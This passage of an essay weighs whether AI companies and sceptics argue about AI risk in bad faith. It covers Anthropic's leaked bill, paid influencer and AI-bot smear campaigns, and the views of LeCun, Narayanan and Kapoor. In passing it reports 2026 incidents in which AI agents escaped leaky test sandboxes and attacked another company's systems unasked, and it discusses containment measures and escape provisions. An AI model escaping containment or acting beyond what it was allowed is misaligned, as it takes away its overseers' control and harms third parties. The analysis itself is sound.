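Chatbot subscribers made the same point in court on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

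The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives said they liked the same idea. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation. The lawsuit is a useful reminder that rivals often have good-sounding reasons for agreeing to do less, which is why antitrust law exists. But the companies can't be sure of the profit in the example, because they have other competitors. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a slowdown that didn't include China could lose the companies customers. Amodei also asked for permission in public before making any deal, whereas cartels usually make their deals in secret.

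### The laws Anthropic has asked for

The capture charge has to be tested against Anthropic's lobbying record, which is mixed. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Sacks's complaint about start-ups doesn't fit this law as it would fit the toy-testing rules that burdened small toymakers. But Anthropic already published such plans, so the law required little change from it. It has since disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

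On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay the evaluators.

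Congress already had a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's draft. The draft had no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft on some points, including security and what to do if a model escapes.

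Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

Six weeks after the leak, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei asked for something considerably stricter.

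| | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators with employee-like access inside each company |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is imminent | Government can block releases and internal training through a defined administrative process |
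| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

He also wrote that obeying the rules should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause by carelessness, a view Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Philip Morris would not have made this concession, since it hoped regulation would shift liability away from it.

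The leaked draft is the nearest thing we have to a private record of what Anthropic wants. Nothing in it suggests that the company thinks the danger is invented, and a company that did would be unlikely to write provisions for escaped models into a confidential bill. But Anthropic asked Congress for much less in the draft than its chief executive was asking of the industry in public. That supports the accusation that its policy is self-serving, though it gives little support to Sacks's version. He accused Anthropic of seeking heavy rules to crush small rivals, whereas this draft would have made it harder for the government to stop any company's model, including Anthropic's own. Hashim traced the draft to the company's fear of a hostile administration, which is a more ordinary motive than wanting to crush start-ups.

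The sharpest critics of the draft were people who share Amodei's fears. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim's publisher has taken money from Moskovitz's foundation. If the people warning about AI were a front for the company, we would expect these critics to have praised its bill.

On 7 December Amodei conceded that the company should not have presented the draft as a complete bill, and that its override of state laws was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report with a translation of his post. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict rules, and promised that it would support his five November principles in Congress and the states. He deserves less credit for this correction than if he had volunteered it, because it came only after a leak and weeks of criticism. But the promise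 is specific enough to check. He expects a busy few months for AI legislation, and critics will be able to compare the bills that Anthropic's lobbyists support, and the amendments they ask for, with the right-hand column of the table.

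## Are those who play down AI risk paid to spread doubt?

Critics accuse the AI industry of paying sceptics to make a real danger look doubtful, as campaigners once accused the cigarette companies of doing. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, argued that companies expecting large profits from AI would have the same reason as the cigarette makers to cast doubt on warnings that might bring regulation. But he thought most doubts about superintelligence had so far been honest.

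Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, made the comparison more bluntly. He wrote that cigarette makers had for years called their product safe, that oil companies had dismissed climate concerns "despite knowing better", and that people whose careers depend on AI have an obvious conflict of interest about its dangers. He was accusing sceptics of biased judgment rather than deceit, since he also called them "very smart, ethical human beings" and gave innocent reasons for their mistake, such as having heard only weak versions of the argument.

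The comparison assumes that AI risk is as well established as the harm from smoking, which is still in dispute. Cigarette makers contradicted what government committees had concluded from decades of data. Yampolskiy also refers to a scientific consensus, but it is largely that of the AI safety community, and people who join that community are usually worried already. He makes some allowance for this by treating doubts about future superintelligence as scepticism instead of denial, because the evidence there is weaker. He also cites a panel convened in 2009 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose members doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Nobody was selling anything like today's AI then, so the industry's present interests can't explain their doubts.

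In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in news coverage of AI. They listed 27 ways for companies to sway rules and opinion, from lobbying to minimising harm. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked 249 instances of these methods. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the study shows that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

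The count is less reliable than it sounds. The researchers took 25 of the articles from their own collection on this subject and picked the other 75 from Reuters reports with relevant titles. Before the two readers discussed their answers, those answers matched exactly on 21 articles and did not overlap at all on 35. The researchers also counted both hyping AI and playing down its harms as influence, so executives on both sides of the argument over AI risk could add to the total. Birhane's laboratory in Dublin has grants from foundations, including Luminate and the Omidyar Group, that support critics of large technology companies, which is a reason to look closely at its definitions.

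The study's list of eleven recurring arguments is more useful here. The most common are that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires speed. None of them is that AI is harmless. Companies can oppose rules without disputing the evidence of danger, as they do in much of the lobbying that Birhane and colleagues describe.

### Influencers, bots and a rented crowd

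Most of the evidence of paid attacks on people who warn about AI risk comes from Model Republic, the investigative outlet of a nonprofit called the Midas Project. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published there in November 2026, Philip Dowdell reported that a marketing firm called Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. He noticed that the influencers' links passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. Many of the links named Urban Legend as the source of the click, and the firm's old terms and conditions promised creators a fee for actions their followers took, such as clicking. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen of the campaigns did.

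This is good evidence that someone paid the influencers, but much weaker evidence of who did. Urban Legend declined to comment. One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, which has links to David Sacks. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about selling chips to China. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line. The campaigns included attacks on "AI doomers", but much of this was a quarrel among companies and political factions that had little to do with whether AI could escape human control.

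Build American AI also paid influencers to praise American AI in posts about family routines and productivity tips, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect their names, or roughly a dollar each.

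Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen at the news site Acutus, and forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project. In April 2026, Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen almost certainly did not exist. Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months, and a program that detects AI writing classed 69% of them as wholly AI-generated and 28% as partly so. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's publicly readable code also included a button for generating a story draft and a box for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. According to the site's records, whoever ran it published 42 articles that its own software had marked as needing revision.

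Johnston was less sure who had paid. The head of a public relations firm in New Hampshire had shared Acutus articles, and the firm's client list included Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston prefaced his conclusion with "If I'm right". PauseAI, a campaign group that Acutus had attacked, went further in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, writing that the trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Leading the Future answered that a contractor had used the site without its knowledge and no longer worked for it, according to Obsolete. That answer confirms a link, but not that anyone at the super PAC ordered the articles. OpenAI denies giving the super PAC any money. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called the site "a clumsy experiment that failed", and few people seem to have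 noticed it before Johnston did.

Johnston's analysis of the backlash that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation rests on weaker evidence. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the White House were among the busiest critics. But a search for attacks will find them whether or not they were coordinated, and a thread with 173 million views would have provoked angry replies even if nobody had organised them. Johnston also named frequent posters with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who think the fears are industry hype.

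Model Republic is on the warners' side. Johnston set up the Midas Project to pressure AI companies over catastrophic risk, among other things. The Midas Project reported in 2024 that its money came mainly from individuals and that its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money. The Midas Project refuses contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, but that doesn't rule out Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who doesn't run it. One reader who admired the Acutus article asked Model Republic to disclose its funding. The outlet's leanings matter little for the tracked links and the website code, since anyone can inspect them. But they could affect its choice of targets, and nobody has searched as hard for paid posts that praise the warners.

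### What the campaigns lied about

The people behind these campaigns mostly misled the public about who was speaking. Acutus described its work as "independent reporting", and most of the influencers did not label their posts as advertisements, though they probably were. The worst example is a pair of X accounts that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz linked to Build American AI. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as someone warning about AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". If Johnston and Lorenz are right, someone working for the industry's side invented a violent extremist who would make people who sincerely warn about AI look dangerous.

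That is deceit, but it resembles Monsanto's ghostwriting more than the cigarette makers' denials. None of the records shows that the funders privately believed AI could cause a catastrophe while paying others to deny it, though nobody has obtained the internal files of Leading the Future or Andreessen Horowitz.

### The donors

Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that professional AI risk experts "are paid to be doomers". His firm owns part of OpenAI and has stakes in many other AI companies, so by his own reasoning listeners should discount him too. The prior-position test doesn't help him much, because his financial interest is about as old as his opinion. He was investing in software, and praising it, long before most people argued about regulating AI.

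In May 2023 Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever published an article on OpenAI's website that proposed an international authority to inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects, citing the possibility of existential risk. Two years later Brockman and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules. The two positions are partly compatible, since the 2023 article also asked governments to spare less capable models from burdensome rules, and Leading the Future says it wants a single national standard in place of many state laws. But its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on safety plans for the largest models, the ones Brockman had wanted inspected.

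Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the industry network and its pro-safety rival together spent $50.7 million on primary elections, of which $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing Bores, who lost. The industry's advertisements did not necessarily tell voters anything about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements can't be manufactured doubt, because they make no claim about the danger. They are meant to elect friendly legislators, whatever voters think about AI.

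*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman gave $25 million but now has no plans to give the rest. In June he told colleagues that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI. He gave up political influence to spare his company embarrassment, so we learn little from his withdrawal about how dangerous he thinks AI is.

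### Yann LeCun before, during and after Meta

The case of individual sceptics differs from that of anonymous websites. Accusers mention LeCun most often, because he worked for Meta (called Facebook when he joined) from December 2013 until the end of 2025.

In the autumn of 2013, shortly before Facebook announced that it had hired him, LeCun complained online that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. So he disliked exaggeration before Facebook paid him. But he was complaining about inflated claims of what AI could do, not warnings of catastrophe, so the remark is too general to show that his doubts about AI risk also came before the job.

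In a 2019 article for Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and that intelligence alone would not give a machine that desire. In 2023 LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" and accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for rules that would shut down open AI research. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so these views suited his employer. The best evidence that the company did not choose his opinions for him is that he also kept saying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending billions of dollars on them.

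Yann LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction after leaving Meta, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), but he has a new stake in the debate. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and that he regards large language models as a dead end. He was raising $1 billion for the company while warning of a "big bubble explosion" at other AI companies, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). Investors have more reason to fund him if they agree that his rivals' models are not very intelligent, and the belief that those models are not very dangerous rests on the same view.

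We can judge LeCun's argument without knowing whether his shares have influenced him. At a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, apart from mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge that humans have already gathered, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But those who warn about AI risk expect the trouble to start with software, because they fear that AI will build its own successors and break into other computers. LeCun also blames the summer's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test their models, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. That may explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they attacked another company's systems when nobody had asked them to.

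### Two false claims

In November 2023 Andreessen, Horowitz, LeCun and others signed a letter to President Biden objecting to his executive order on AI. One worry about AI models is that they are "black boxes", meaning that even their makers can't say why they give a particular answer. The signatories wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". This was false. Anyone can read the billions of numbers that make up an openly published model without understanding what they do. Six months earlier, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons (the small units that do the calculating) in the much smaller GPT-2. Only about 1,000 scored well. Andreessen's firm nevertheless gave the same assurance to a committee of the British House of Lords.

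The claim mattered because a regulator who could see why a model behaves as it does would need other safeguards less. LeCun had the expertise to know the claim was wrong. But people sign joint letters without weighing every sentence, so carelessness would explain the signatures just as well as deceit would. Nobody has published a private message in which a signatory admitted that the claim was wrong.

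The other claim concerned SB 1047, the California safety bill. In 2024 Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, circulated a letter warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people might misuse their products. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz made a similar claim. The bill did require some developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury means swearing to something you know is false, so an honest mistake would not count. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, explained this to both firms in an open letter, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted the jail claim among several misrepresentations of the bill. The firms' more reasonable complaint was that a vague duty combined with a sworn certificate would frighten cautious people. Legislators removed the perjury clause that August, and the governor vetoed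 the bill the next month.

By the earlier calculation, two mistakes that favour the speaker's cause should raise a listener's suspicion of bias from 50% to about 76%. That is too high here, because critics picked these two out of everything the industry's defenders have written. Those who warn about AI risk also made a mistake that favoured their own cause when they exaggerated how much the chatbots of 2023 could help someone plan a biological attack.

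### Who underestimated AI?

Many sceptics also expected AI to improve slowly, which we can now check. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July.

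Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity that urges people to work on AI risk, so the result suits him. But he also scored his own predictions. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. LeCun has also been badly wrong. In 2022 he said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were answering that question correctly within about a year.

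The sceptics could still be right about the risk despite these errors, because forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting what it will do to us. Someone could have predicted the 94% and still expected people to stay in control. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts three years later, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to those who warn about AI risk, helped to pay for the tournament, which produced the superforecasters' strikingly low estimate.

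The forecasting record does weaken one sceptical argument, that there is plenty of time to prepare. Anyone who relied on that argument in 2024 should be less confident in it now.

### The best case from sceptics without industry money

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, expect even powerful AI to spread through the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate what a model can do in a test from the products that companies build with it, and both of these from the slow process of changing how people work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed, which would leave time to notice problems and fix them.

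They also distinguish ability from power. A model may be better than any human at some task, but people decide what it has access to. Engineers already know how to limit the damage from a component they don't fully trust, by restricting its permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and building in ways to shut it off. A system that pursued its goals in a dangerously literal way would probably fail in small matters first, so companies would not want to put it in charge of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer security. They oppose drastic limits on who may build AI, because these would concentrate the technology in a few hands.

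Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, don't work for an AI company or its lobbyists. Their reputations are tied to the book, but any academic has a similar stake in being right. Other researchers without industry jobs reach a similar conclusion by different routes. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued alongside Yann LeCun in a 2023 public debate that AI is not an existential threat, so a listener who discounts LeCun because of his ties to Meta can still get much of the case from her. Many AI researchers say in surveys that there is some chance of disaster, but most don't name it as their main worry.

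The AI industry itself poses the most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new tool, but an AI company can start using its latest model within days to build the next one. If AI speeds up its own development, its slow spread through the rest of the economy may not provide the time they are counting on. They also rely on companies to limit what their models can reach, and in the summer of 2026 some of the best-funded laboratories in the world failed to do this in their own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call these security failures, which other industries have learned to reduce. Those who warn about AI risk could reply that no other industry has had to contain a product that keeps getting better at breaking out.

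The two sides are closer on policy than the accusations suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had yet solved the alignment problem, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that governments should require more transparency from the companies and watch for signs that a company was secretly using AI to speed up its own research. They still disagreed about how soon, if ever, AI would stop being a normal technology, and no information about anyone's funding would settle that. It would help to see whether companies that adopt strict security can contain their most capable agents, and whether AI research speeds up once AI does most of it.
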